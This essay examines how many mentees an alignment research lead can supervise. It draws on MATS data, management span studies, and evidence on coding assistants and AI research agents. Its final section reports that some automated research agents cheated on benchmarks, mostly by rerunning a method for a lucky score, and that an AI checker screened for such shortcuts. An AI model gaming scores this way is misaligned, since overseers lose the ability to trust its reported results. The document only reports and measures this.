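The two hours for a mentee with their own question match the median in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. The other times are assumptions, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact numbers. A lead will gain little from a shared agenda if variants need almost as much individual attention as separate questions.

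Mentees' projects might be variants of one another that apply one method to different models or change one part of a common training procedure. The MATS stream descriptions for autumn 2026 include a stream that builds realistic benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity. Its mentors assign the direction and let fellows choose their tactics. What one fellow learns about making a benchmark realistic is probably useful to the others, so the lead can explain it once in a group meeting.

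Mentees with their own research questions need separate conversations, but the lead can do some of the work beforehand. In one stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens, the mentors give fellows a short list of projects and discuss which would suit them. Writing the list takes time before the programme begins, but it rules out many bad questions. The fellows still work on different projects, so the lead has to follow each one separately.

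The AI and biosecurity mentor described earlier, whose fellow may spend the first week trying out projects, is closest to the last row. The search ends when the mentee settles on a question, so a lead who doesn't have room for three mentees in the first week may have room in the sixth.

The hours mentors promise do not follow this order. The cybersecurity mentors, who assign the direction, offer one hour a week, the same total as the biosecurity mentor with the open brief. The mentors with the short list offer 30 to 60 minutes. Only the Alignment Research Center, where mentor and fellow choose the project together, often provides well over an hour.

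One explanation is that mentors with open-ended briefs look for more independent fellows. The biosecurity mentor expects the fellow to drive the technical work alone. The mentors of the physical defences stream want someone who will contact experts, build prototypes and keep trying different approaches. A fellow who can do that needs less help with an unsettled question, so an hour a week may be enough. The promised hours are also only defaults, and MATS has not published how many hours these mentors spent.

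A lead can therefore direct several independent researchers on open questions, or several beginners on a well-defined agenda. Beginners working on open questions take more of the lead's time, because the lead has to deal with both the unclear direction and the mentees' inexperience.

### What studies of managers add

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. Early management writers favoured a fixed limit, usually between three and eight. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a US Army War College review, traces the limit to ideas about human attention and probably to military practice. Companies often ignored it. In a 1951 survey of 100 large companies, more than half of the presidents had nine or more executives reporting to them.

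V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, gave a mathematical argument for small spans in 1933. He counted a manager's relationships with each subordinate, with every grouping of subordinates, and the subordinates' relationships with each other. The totals for n subordinates follow the formula

n × (2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Graicunas calculated that three subordinates produce 18 relationships, five produce 100 and eight produce 1,080. But he did not estimate how often each relationship needs attention, and he accepted that the numbers matter much less when subordinates' work is unconnected. Lyndall Urwick later turned the argument into a rule that a manager should directly supervise five or at most six people "whose work interlocks".

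Mentees' work can be similar without interlocking. Five mentees who test one method on five models can each finish even if the others fail. But if one mentee builds a dataset, another trains models on it and a third analyses the models, a mistake in the dataset holds up all three, and the lead has to sort it out. A shared agenda raises the ratio of mentees to leads most when the lead can divide it into pieces that mentees can finish alone.

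Lockheed Missiles and Space Company tried to quantify such differences in the early 1960s. According to Rogers, who draws on an account by Harold Stieglitz, its analysts chose seven factors that affect a manager's load. They scored six, giving more points for a heavier burden, and used the seventh, help from assistants, as a multiplier that reduces the total. The table applies these factors to the cybersecurity benchmark stream, using rough judgements based on the stream's description.

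| Factor | What it covers | Burden in the benchmark stream |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of functions | How alike the jobs are | Light, since all fellows build benchmarks |
| Geographic contiguity | How near people are to the manager | Light in one office, heavier if some are in London and others in Berkeley |
| Complexity of functions | The nature of the work | Heavy |
| Direction and control | How much attention people need | Moderate, since fellows choose their own tactics |
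| Coordination | Time spent keeping work aligned | Light if the benchmarks are separate |
| Planning | The difficulty of setting future objectives | Moderate to heavy, since mentors set the direction |
| Organisational assistance | Help from assistants and staff | Some relief, since research managers meet most fellows weekly |

Suppose the six factors add up to 34 points and the research manager reduces the total by 10%, to about 31. On Lockheed's scale, the suggested span for middle managers is five to eight people at 31 to 33 points. If each fellow then chooses a separate question, the jobs become less alike, fellows need more attention and planning gets harder. If this adds eight points, the total is 42, or about 38 after the reduction, and the suggested span falls to four to six. These point totals are invented, so the example shows only how the method works and how a change of direction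 would affect the result.

Even if the points were accurate, the suggested spans would be hard to apply to alignment research. A middle manager's main job is to manage, whereas many leads mentor for about one day a week. Scaling a span of five to eight people down to one day in five gives 1.0 to 1.6 people, fewer than many leads direct. That scaling is too crude to use as a limit, since a lead may do much of the planning as part of their own research anyway. It is also unclear which span to start from. Lockheed suggested about twice as many people for first-line supervisors, who direct the people doing the work, as for middle managers. A research lead also directs the people doing the work, but that work is closer in difficulty to a middle manager's.

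Lockheed also designed the method around its own jobs, tested it against actual cases and treated it only as a guide. It made limited use of the method, and each time the span grew and the company needed fewer staff. Rogers reports no evidence on whether the work got better or worse.

The better evidence on performance comes from airlines. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001), Jody Hoffer Gittell used surveys at several sites, company records, and interviews or observations to compare groups of workers who prepare aircraft for departure. Groups whose supervisors oversaw fewer people coordinated better and performed better.

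*Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership* recounts that many researchers at the time thought companies empowered workers by removing supervisors, and that Gittell had predicted well-coordinated airlines would need fewer of them. But Southwest, the better-coordinated airline, had an average of 8.7 frontline airport workers per supervisor, while American Airlines had 33.8. Southwest's supervisors loaded bags and filled gaps at the gates, and when a flight was late they worked with staff to find out why. American's supervisors had little time for coaching. They relied on measures of delays and tried to establish which group to blame, and one supervisor said they only had time for "the bad apples".

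Gittell thinks small spans help most when people's tasks depend on each other and the work gives little useful feedback. Workers can often see for themselves how a standalone task went, but they may need a supervisor to interpret the result of one step in a longer process. Research with an unclear direction has the same problem, since a plot can look convincing but mean nothing. The airline comparison supports more contact per mentee, but it doesn't favour a particular ratio of mentees to leads. Southwest's ratio of 8.7 workers per supervisor is higher than that of almost every alignment stream, and the two airlines differed in more than the number of supervisors.

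Other studies vary too much to give a standard number. The Zimbabwe Independent's *What is the optimum number of subordinates for a manager*, a newspaper summary of the research, mentions average spans from nine to 77 people per manager. In one comparison it cites, the mean was 30 in human services and 16 in technical services. Larger spans generally went with worse performance, but no size was best everywhere. Zoller and Muldoon (2020), in *Journey of a concept*, explain that researchers largely lost interest in the subject because too many factors affect the span to study it precisely. Meier, a political scientist, also found few empirical studies.

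There is even less evidence from research and development. *Management in Scientific Labs*, from the World Management Survey, describes knowledge of how scientific laboratories organise their work as largely anecdotal. Lab Manager, a trade publication, reports that supervisors with a lot of hands-on work of their own become less engaged as their teams grow. Larger teams perform more consistently when people stay engaged, particularly where the laboratory relies on standard workflows. An alignment lead usually has research of their own, and mentees with unsettled questions have no standard workflow, so a large group is riskier for the lead than for the manager of a testing laboratory.

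Managers of routine work and research mentors both have limited hours, deal with unexpected problems and need to know when someone is struggling. But a supervisor on an airport ramp knows what a good departure looks like and learns within the hour whether it happened. A research lead may need weeks to learn whether a mentee's work was good, and also has to teach the mentee to judge this without help. The most useful idea for alignment in the older management literature is Peter Drucker's view that the limit on a manager's span depends on how much assistance and teaching subordinates need to reach their own objectives.

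Managers also differ in how much independence they allow. Sears, the American retailer, once moved store managers who had added a layer of supervisors into stores without one, and managers who delegated freely into stores with one. Sears hoped all the stores would end up with wide spans. The managers who delegated removed the layer, but the others recreated it in their new stores. Rogers doesn't say how many managers were moved, so this is more an anecdote than an experiment. Still, a lead who likes to check every decision will probably need a small group, even if the mentees could manage without the checking.

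### Apprenticeship or a shared agenda

Rocket and colleagues found that most MATS mentors shaped their scholars' projects instead of assigning them, so most streams fall between the extremes. The scholar usually brings or develops part of the idea, and the lead narrows it. This takes more of the lead's judgement per person than handing out variants, but less than an unguided search.

Scholars' comments in the same retrospective show how this can fail. One scholar with two mentors described being "mostly on my own" because the direction was so open. Another liked the intellectual freedom but wanted a mentor who knew the project in more detail. By contrast, a scholar who considered mentorship the best part of MATS said the mentor's advice on direction was consistently good and their research would have been far less valuable without it. Rocket and colleagues chose these comments as examples,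 so the comments don't show how common each experience was. Scholars rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, which suggests most were satisfied.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's case for one-to-one apprenticeship explains why direction is hard to teach in groups. He describes two kinds of help from a mentor, one of which the mentee could in principle get elsewhere, such as knowledge from a textbook or the lessons of a mistake. A mentor speeds up learning from a mistake by noticing it early and explaining the general pattern behind it. The mentor has to step in before the mentee wastes too much time, but not so early that the mentee never learns to notice the problem alone.

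The other kind consists of skills that the mentor can't put into words or doesn't notice using. Wentworth thinks mentors pass these on mainly by demonstration. One person works on a problem while the other watches, and then they swap. Often neither can say exactly what the mentor does differently, but the mentee gradually learns to imitate it. Choosing a promising question seems to be one of these skills. If Wentworth is right, a lead who replaces individual sessions with lectures and written advice will keep most of the first kind of help and lose much of the second.

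The MATS scholars' self-ratings fit this argument. They rose less for research taste than for technical depth or breadth of knowledge, and least, by 1.25 points out of ten, for the ability to explain how a project would reduce AI risk. But the differences are small, and there was no comparison group of scholars who got more individual attention.

Leads can greatly reduce how much direction mentees need by choosing the agenda and the people well. If the lead has already found a good question, mentees can do useful work on it before they have learned to find one themselves. Mentees who already have some research taste also need less teaching. Neel Nanda does both to some extent. In winter 2023–24 his scholars all worked on interpretability, and he chose them mostly for their work in the research sprint. They kept their sprint projects, so they began the main phase with a question and some evidence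 that they could make progress on it. Ten such scholars need much less direction than ten people who are still looking for a topic.

Nanda's live research sessions suggest that a lead can show thirty people at once how to decide which experiment to run next. However, the lead can't watch all thirty make that decision themselves and correct each of them, and on Wentworth's account the mentee's own attempts are half of the method. Mentees working in pairs can give each other a little of this feedback by questioning each other's choices, but neither may know better than the other.

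The disagreement therefore depends on what the mentees are there for. A lead who wants more research done on an established agenda can direct many people, if they are strong enough to work on it. A lead who wants mentees to leave with better judgement about research questions has to spend time with each of them. Selection doesn't remove the need for that time, because it finds people who already have good judgement but doesn't teach it to anyone else. Where a lead has to do both, it makes sense to handle code problems and background in the group and keep individual time for decisions about direction.

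Putting a large group on one agenda is also risky, because all the mentees' projects may fail together if the agenda rests on a mistake. MATS can accept this risk in a single stream because it deliberately chooses mentors with varied agendas, but a small organisation with one lead doesn't have that protection. In the earlier example, a lead with 16 hours a week could direct 8.8 people on a single agenda. If two of them worked on separate questions instead, the total would fall to 7.6, so the lead would give up roughly one mentee for some protection against a bad agenda.

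## Short programmes and the cost of starting

A lead has to choose each mentee, agree on a question with them, and show them the code, data and tools. This start-up work takes about as long whether the mentee stays for ten weeks or a year, so a short programme spreads it over fewer weeks.

If S is the number of start-up hours per mentee and T is the length of the programme in weeks, each mentee takes m + S ÷ T hours a week on average. The earlier capacity formula then becomes

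N = (H − g) ÷ (m + S ÷ T)

A lead who has seven hours a week for individual mentees and spends two on each has time for 3.5 mentees if starting takes no extra time. If each mentee also needs 15 start-up hours, a ten-week programme adds 1.5 hours a week per mentee, and the lead has time for 7 ÷ 3.5 = 2.0 mentees. A 26-week programme adds 0.6 hours a week per mentee, and the lead has time for 2.7.

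| Length of programme | 5 start-up hours | 15 start-up hours | 30 start-up hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 12 weeks | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 26 weeks | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 52 weeks | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

These figures are for a lead who uses every available hour. A lead who plans to use only 80% of them has time for 1.6 mentees over ten weeks and 2.2 over 26 weeks.

A lead who ran ten-week programmes back to back would still train more people, about ten a year compared with five or six in 26-week programmes. But the ten would do about 104 weeks of research in total, compared with about 141 for the five or six, because the lead would spend 43% of the mentoring time getting people started instead of 22%.

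### Where the start-up hours go

The 15 hours are a guess. Mentors agree that starting takes a lot of time, but they seldom estimate how much. Randorithms' *Working with undergrads* (2022), a blog post on supervising computer science students, says training takes substantial up-front effort and that in some fields the teaching can take months. Christopher Newport University's *Research Apprentice Mentor Expectations* tells mentors to spend more time with a student at the start, mainly to check that the problem is interesting but easy enough for quick early progress.

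The time spent on selection is easier to estimate. Acceptance rates in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort ranged from 2.6% to 33%. At 15 minutes per application, reading would take 9.6 hours for each accepted scholar at the lowest rate and 45 minutes at the highest, before any interviews. One mentor, who knew some of the applicants, scored everyone in a spreadsheet to avoid a conflict of interest and told MATS that it "took a lot of time, without offering huge benefits".

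MATS has since moved some of this work away from mentors. That winter it paid for CodeSignal coding tests, but could afford them for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take a test. By summer 2026, MATS staff and automated scoring handled the early stages. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied and about 600 reached the mentors. MATS made about 120 offers, so mentors as a group had about five candidates for each offer instead of 18. Many candidates applied to several streams, so more than one mentor read their applications.

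Selection that takes less of a lead's time does not necessarily find mentees who need less help. In three MATS cohorts, the coding test predicted whom mentors would admit but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the same people. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. The comparison with ratings covers only admitted applicants, whose scores were probably all fairly high, so the test may still rule out very weak applicants well. Even so, a lead who has only read applications can't be confident about how many hours a new mentee will need.

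Selection also happens months before the project. For the MATS cohort starting on 19 January 2027, mentors review applicants from October to early November. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which each project lead recruits a team, asked leads to apply by 28 September 2025 for projects that ran from 12 January to 19 April 2026. Leads therefore had 15 weeks of part-time preparation for 14 weeks of research. They revised their proposals in October and had five weeks to choose their teams after team applications closed.

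A lead with no other mentees can count the selection hours separately from the programme. If selection takes five of the 15 hours, the ten-week figure rises from 2.0 mentees to 2.3. A lead who takes people from every cohort can't do this, because choosing the next group takes time away from the current one.

The other start-up hours tend to come close together. If the remaining ten fall in the first two weeks, each mentee needs seven hours a week during that time, five for getting started and two for ordinary supervision. One mentee then fills the lead's mentoring hours, and two need 14 hours a week, even though the average over ten weeks looked manageable. The lead can set research aside for a fortnight or stagger the mentees' arrivals by a few weeks, though staggering is difficult in a fellowship with a fixed start date.

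Programmes can also teach common skills centrally. *Bruins-in-Genomics*, a study of an eight-to-ten-week summer programme for undergraduates at UCLA, describes workshops on the software skills needed to analyse genetic sequencing data. Faculty reported that the students made important contributions to their research, though these were the faculty's own impressions. Such teaching works because many biology laboratories use the same methods, but a workshop can't cover one lead's private codebase.

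A lead's start-up time yields less work when mentees are part-time. SPAR, a remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with professionals working on AI risk, asks mentors for projects that need 5 to 20 hours a week from each mentee over three months. A mentee who gives ten hours a week for 12 weeks works 120 hours. If the lead spends 15 hours on start-up, each of those hours yields eight hours of mentee work, compared with 32 for a full-time fellow. SPAR reports that many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them, in which case the lead does not have to repeat the start-up work.

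### Nanda's training phase

Neel Nanda moves much of the start-up work into a separate phase before the main programme. The 30 people in his remote training in winter 2023–24 attended his live sessions and spent three weeks reading papers together and working on research challenges, often programming in pairs. A two-week sprint then largely decided which ten went on to the research phase. To get into the training, applicants had to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on an open problem and show him what they had done.

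This phase covers all three parts of the start-up work. Nanda sees how people work before he commits to them, so he learns more about them than he could from an application. Candidates learn the tools of interpretability in shared sessions, and some scholars later specifically praised the training as a good way to learn them. The accepted pairs keep their sprint projects, so they have a question and some of the code on the first day.

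The training takes a lot of Nanda's time, but he can divide that time among many scholars. If it took 50 hours, that would be five hours for each of the ten scholars he accepted. A lead who ran the same phase to find two scholars would spend 25 hours on each and would do better to choose them by reading applications. This is one reason large streams can be efficient even in a short programme, and why a new lead can't simply copy the method.

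The training phase was also expensive. According to MATS, 24 trainees received a stipend of $4,800. If each received that amount, the stipends cost about $115,000, or $11,500 for every scholar who went on to the research phase. That is nearly as much as each of those scholars was then paid for ten weeks of research.

Some of this effort served purposes other than selection. MATS thinks the training was probably worthwhile for those who didn't get through, and the 14 auditors knew from the start that they could not continue. In a later cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten unsuccessful candidates write papers based on their sprint projects. That was useful to them, but it added supervision that isn't reflected in any count of his mentees.

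### What ten weeks leave time for

MATS's main phase lasted ten weeks in winter 2023–24 and 12 weeks in summer 2026. If a scholar needs two weeks to settle on a question and learn the code, and a final week to prepare a presentation, making the programme 20% longer increases research time by 29%, from seven weeks to nine.

This may explain why first-time mentors in the winter cohort expected too much of the programme. They were perhaps counting on ten full weeks of research, while a lead with experience of a few cohorts would know to expect seven.

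According to its retrospective on the extension that followed, from April to July 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied. Almost all of them wanted to continue because they felt they had only begun to build momentum and were far from having results strong enough to publish. The deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was 22 May, 19 weeks after the main phase began, which is nearly twice as long as that phase lasted.

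About 75% of the extension scholars published their work as a paper, blog post or codebase. Either 57% or about 43% of them published a peer-reviewed paper, because MATS describes its 57% figure in one place as a share of all the scholars and in another as a share of those who published. Either way, much of the publishable work seems to have been finished during the extension. But the extension scholars were a selected group, with their mentors' endorsement and usually outside funding, so those who stopped after ten weeks might not have done as well with the same extra time.

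Even with longer projects, a third of scholars fell short of their goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them. About five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 people who replied were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

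The extension lets leads get more from the hours they have already spent on a fellow, for little extra time. If a fellow takes 15 hours of a lead's time to start, two hours a week for 12 weeks and one hour a week for another 26, the total is 65 hours over 38 weeks. That is 1.7 hours a week, compared with 3.25 if the fellow had left after the main phase. The extension now accounts for about 60% of the time that fellows spend at MATS, according to MATS (2026). This is consistent with its other figures, since three quarters of fellows staying for an extra six months would give 62%.

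The saving depends on mentees who can manage with less help. Former extension scholars advised their successors to prepare for much less frequent contact with their mentors and to plan for their mentors' absence. Mentees also lose some time at the start that could be avoided. In one case, new scholars were extending an earlier scholar's research, but nobody introduced them to that scholar until later. MATS thinks an early conversation could have saved them several weeks of a ten-week programme.

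Evidence from undergraduate research also favours longer projects. *Factors that predict life sciences student persistence in undergraduate research experiences* describes duration as a well-known influence on how much students benefit, because skills and working relationships take time to develop. But students who enjoy research and do it well are more likely to stay, so some of the difference between students in their first year of research and those with several years' experience probably existed from the start. Undergraduates also fit research around their courses, so a year of it may contain fewer hours than a full-time fellowship.

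Short projects also limit what a lead can learn about a mentee. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Leads have good reason to supervise short projects closely, because a wrong turn could use up most of the remaining time, but the result then shows little about what the mentee would have done alone. An extension with fewer meetings gives much better evidence. A lead who writes a reference after ten weeks should therefore say how much of the project's direction they set themselves.

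### Heavier loads for a shorter time

Start-up time reduces the number of mentees a lead can take in a short programme, but a lead can also spend more hours a week on mentoring because the programme is short. Suppose the lead with eight hours a week for mentoring doubles them to 16. After the weekly one-hour group meeting, that leaves enough for 4.3 mentees over ten weeks, even with 15 start-up hours each. The extra eight hours a week take 80 hours, or two working weeks, from the lead's own research. Over a year they would take 416 hours, more than ten working weeks, and few leads could give up that much without stalling their own projects.

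This helps to explain how Nanda could mentor nine or ten people at once. His numbers show what is possible for a few months, but they don't mean that anyone could direct ten beginners continuously. The argument also fails if the load doesn't end, for example when most of the fellows stay for the extension and the next cohort arrives soon afterwards. A lead who plans a heavy ten weeks should skip the following cohort.

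Some organisations suggested to MATS that four-week work trials, used purely for hiring, would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though the trials would produce less research. This need not conflict with the complaint that three months is too short, because a trial only has to show whether someone can work effectively in that particular organisation, not whether they could run a research programme.

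The gain would be much smaller if each candidate needed the usual start-up time. With 15 start-up hours and two hours of supervision a week, a lead with seven hours a week could take 1.2 candidates at a time. Three rounds in 12 weeks would cover 3.7 people, 1.7 times the 2.2 in a single 12-week project. To assess four times as many people as the single project, the lead would have to get each candidate started in less than two hours. For five times as many, the lead would have less than two hours a week for each candidate, including start-up.

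Trials therefore need a task that is ready on the first day, in code that candidates can learn without the lead. Nanda's sprint comes close to this, with about 15 pairs working for two weeks after shared preparation. Candidates on such a task have little chance to show that they can choose a good question, because the lead has already chosen it. To assess that, employers still need a longer project and a lead with time to supervise it.

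## Fast-changing tools and AI research agents

Coding assistants, which are AI programs that write and explain code on request, can either save or take up a lead's time. A mentee can ask an assistant about an error message instead of asking the lead, but can also write more code and run more experiments, and the lead has to judge the results. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with little help, may be able to do some work that used to need a mentee, so the lead can choose to give that work to an agent instead.

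### Fewer questions for the lead

*From Junior to Senior* (2026), an interview study of software engineers, reports that AI has replaced much of the question-answering that senior engineers used to do. One junior engineer asks an AI tool simple questions, such as what a function does. Another recalled a mentor who suggested asking GPT any further questions. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which collected engineers' responses at two points in time, also describes several engineers who ask an assistant before they try a search engine.

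Mentees who ask fewer questions may still need help. One junior engineer in *From Junior to Senior* said that senior colleagues were usually too busy to review code thoroughly. During an earlier internship, the engineer's mentor had implied that the internet had an answer for everything, which the engineer took as a hint to ask fewer questions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell in 2026 at office hours where several teams helped researchers with their experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions. OpenAI sells AI tools and has an interest in showing that they work. The questions went to support teams, not mentors, so the decline mostly concerns technical help. According to OpenAI, people still set the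 research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) starts from the same kind of model as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, and also predicts that each manager can direct more people when information is easier to get. Easier communication could raise or lower that number, because each question takes the manager less time but workers ask more questions.

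Bloom and colleagues studied manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Where production workers had software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing, they made more decisions themselves and plant managers had more people reporting to them. Where firms had data networks, workers had less independence, and there was no clear effect on the number of people reporting to each manager. The researchers tried to separate cause from correlation only for networks and for the databases that plant managers use, so the link between design software and more people per manager could arise partly because better-run factories buy that software.

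A coding assistant makes information easier to get, so under the model, leads may be able to direct more mentees. But mentees who work faster can also bring the lead more questions, as in the earlier example of 20 problems a week. An assistant also saves time on communication only for the mentee, who can produce a five-page update in a few minutes that the lead still has to read in full.

### More work to judge

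In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

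AI tools probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.46. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
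| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the totals by the shares shows that the number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, while the number without one rose about fourfold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People therefore gave about as much careful attention as before, and nearly all the extra code went through on a silent approval or an automated review.

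The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would not reveal slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Mistakes in research code are often harder to notice. A faulty change to a product may break something customers use, but a faulty experiment can run without errors and give the wrong number.

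Silent approval is also worse for a mentee than for an experienced developer, because the mentee learns nothing from it and the lead learns little that could go into a reference letter.

The company put no limit on what developers spent on AI tools, which makes it a favourable case, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound. Pull requests also differ from research results. The study is still a useful warning for leads, because output grew for months while the number of comments per reviewer hardly changed.

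A junior's extra output may take longer to review than a senior's. MATS heard in interviews in late 2025 that experienced engineers recognise and correct badly designed AI code, while junior engineers often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite all of it. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), which draws on interviews with 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon, reports a similar complaint from a senior manager that junior developers' code was often optimised for the wrong things and other people spent extra time fixing it.

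He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers in how much AI raised their output. The gain was about 27% for engineers in the lowest grade, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for staff engineers, the next grade up. This is consistent with the interviews, because the study measured how much engineers produced, not how good it was. If juniors produce nearly as much extra code but check it less well, their supervisors have to do more of the checking. However, the complaints come from small interview studies, and some are seniors' opinions of juniors.

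### When the ratio widens

A lead can direct more mentees only if the questions that tools answer would have taken more of the lead's time than the extra results take to judge. Suppose a mentee needs u hours a week of help with questions and r hours of review. Tools save a share s of the time on questions and multiply the time on review by v. The lead's hours per mentee then fall only if

u × s > r × (v − 1)

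The table uses the earlier example of a lead who has seven hours a week for individual mentees and spends two hours on each, so the lead has time for 3.5 mentees. It assumes that one of the two hours goes to questions and the other to reviewing results.

| Time spent reviewing results | Tools save 25% of question time | Tools save 50% | Tools save 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
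| 1.25 times as much | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 times as much | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Twice as much | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

He et al. estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. If the time a lead spends on review grew by the same factor, tools would have to cut the time spent on questions by 46% for the lead to direct as many mentees as before. If review time doubled, the lead would have time for fewer mentees unless tools answered every question.

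The time saved is also easy to overestimate, because tools tend to answer the short questions. Suppose a mentee used to ask four questions a week, two that took the lead 15 minutes each and two that took 45. If a tool answers the two short ones, the lead gets half as many questions but saves only a quarter of the time.

However, review time doesn't have to grow in step with output, because a lead can ask mentees to bring only their most important results. This works if mentees choose well, but it makes chance results harder to spot. Suppose a mentee tests ten ideas that are all wrong, and each experiment has a 5% chance of looking like a success by accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and a lead who sees only that result has no reason to doubt it. Before AI assistants, the mentee might have had time for only two of the ten experiments, and the chance would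 have been about 10%.

As a precaution, mentees can record every experiment they run and give the total whenever they present a result. This takes the lead very little time. The lead can also ask them to repeat their best result with a new random seed or new data before spending an hour discussing it.

### Technical advice that goes out of date

Leads also know less about the tools than they used to, because the tools change quickly. At the company He and colleagues studied, usage records for the coding tool Cursor begin in February 2025. Claude Code, a competitor, appeared in the records in July and soon became the main tool, and the company dropped Cursor in February 2026. Three new AI models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. A lead who wrote a guide to the company's tools in spring 2025 would have had to replace it within a year.

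Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Advice on experimental design lasts longer than advice on tools. An experiment that needs a control group still needs one after the tools change, and mislabelled examples in a dataset are still a problem. It therefore makes sense for leads to concentrate on experimental design and let mentees learn the tools from people who use them every day.

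Mentees may soon know more about the tools than their lead does. In He and colleagues' study, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and double the earlier level after nine. A mentee who codes full-time will gain experience much faster than a lead who codes one day a week. Most fellowships end after about three months, though, so a fellow who is new to the tools may get much of the benefit only after leaving.

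Managers were an exception. Their output rose by about 86%, the most of any group, although there were only 42 of them and many had probably written little code before. AI tools could also help research leads return to hands-on work, and a lead who writes code again will give better technical advice. But a lead who takes the time for coding from mentoring will have time for fewer mentees.

### Directing agents instead of mentees

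Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, so researchers have to choose which to work on. They built AI agents to work on one of these problems, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents did better than human researchers.

A later experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme covered more problems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and received a score from public benchmarks.

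Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, first overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score.

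They also tested whether the agents benefited from human direction. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea performed about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own. A lead's suggestion about where to start therefore seems to add little on problems like these. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that train the models, while the experienced researchers were paid $150 an hour.

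Unlike many alignment questions, these problems had benchmarks that could score an answer without a person's judgement. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and a lead who spent ten minutes reading about each would need more than 33 eight-hour days. Chen and colleagues instead relied on the scores and on another AI model that checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. A later check found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. In two thirds of these cases, agents reran the same method to get a lucky score. A lead faces the same problem when a mentee reports the best of ten results. People still had to choose the benchmarks and inspect examples from each one by hand.

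Agents do much worse when their answers can't be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and access to additional computing power. The original researchers then graded the results as conference submissions, on a scale from one to six. The agents' papers got a two and a one, both clear rejections.

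The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about how to use that work. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas would work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different AI model and got similar results. They ran only five trials in total, including two pilots, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

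The same experiment offers some evidence on whether AI tools could take over part of a lead's reviewing. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. But the AI reviewers listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and one recommended accepting some early drafts. Both final papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. For now, a mentee could reasonably run a draft through such a tool before the lead reads it, as long as the lead reads just as carefully after a favourable review.

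The human reviews took days. A review that takes two working days uses 16 hours, nearly as much as the 20 hours of mentor time that the median MATS scholar gets over ten weeks. A lead would not normally need to examine a weak paper so thoroughly, but an agent that works alone for six days can still take a good deal of a lead's time at the end.

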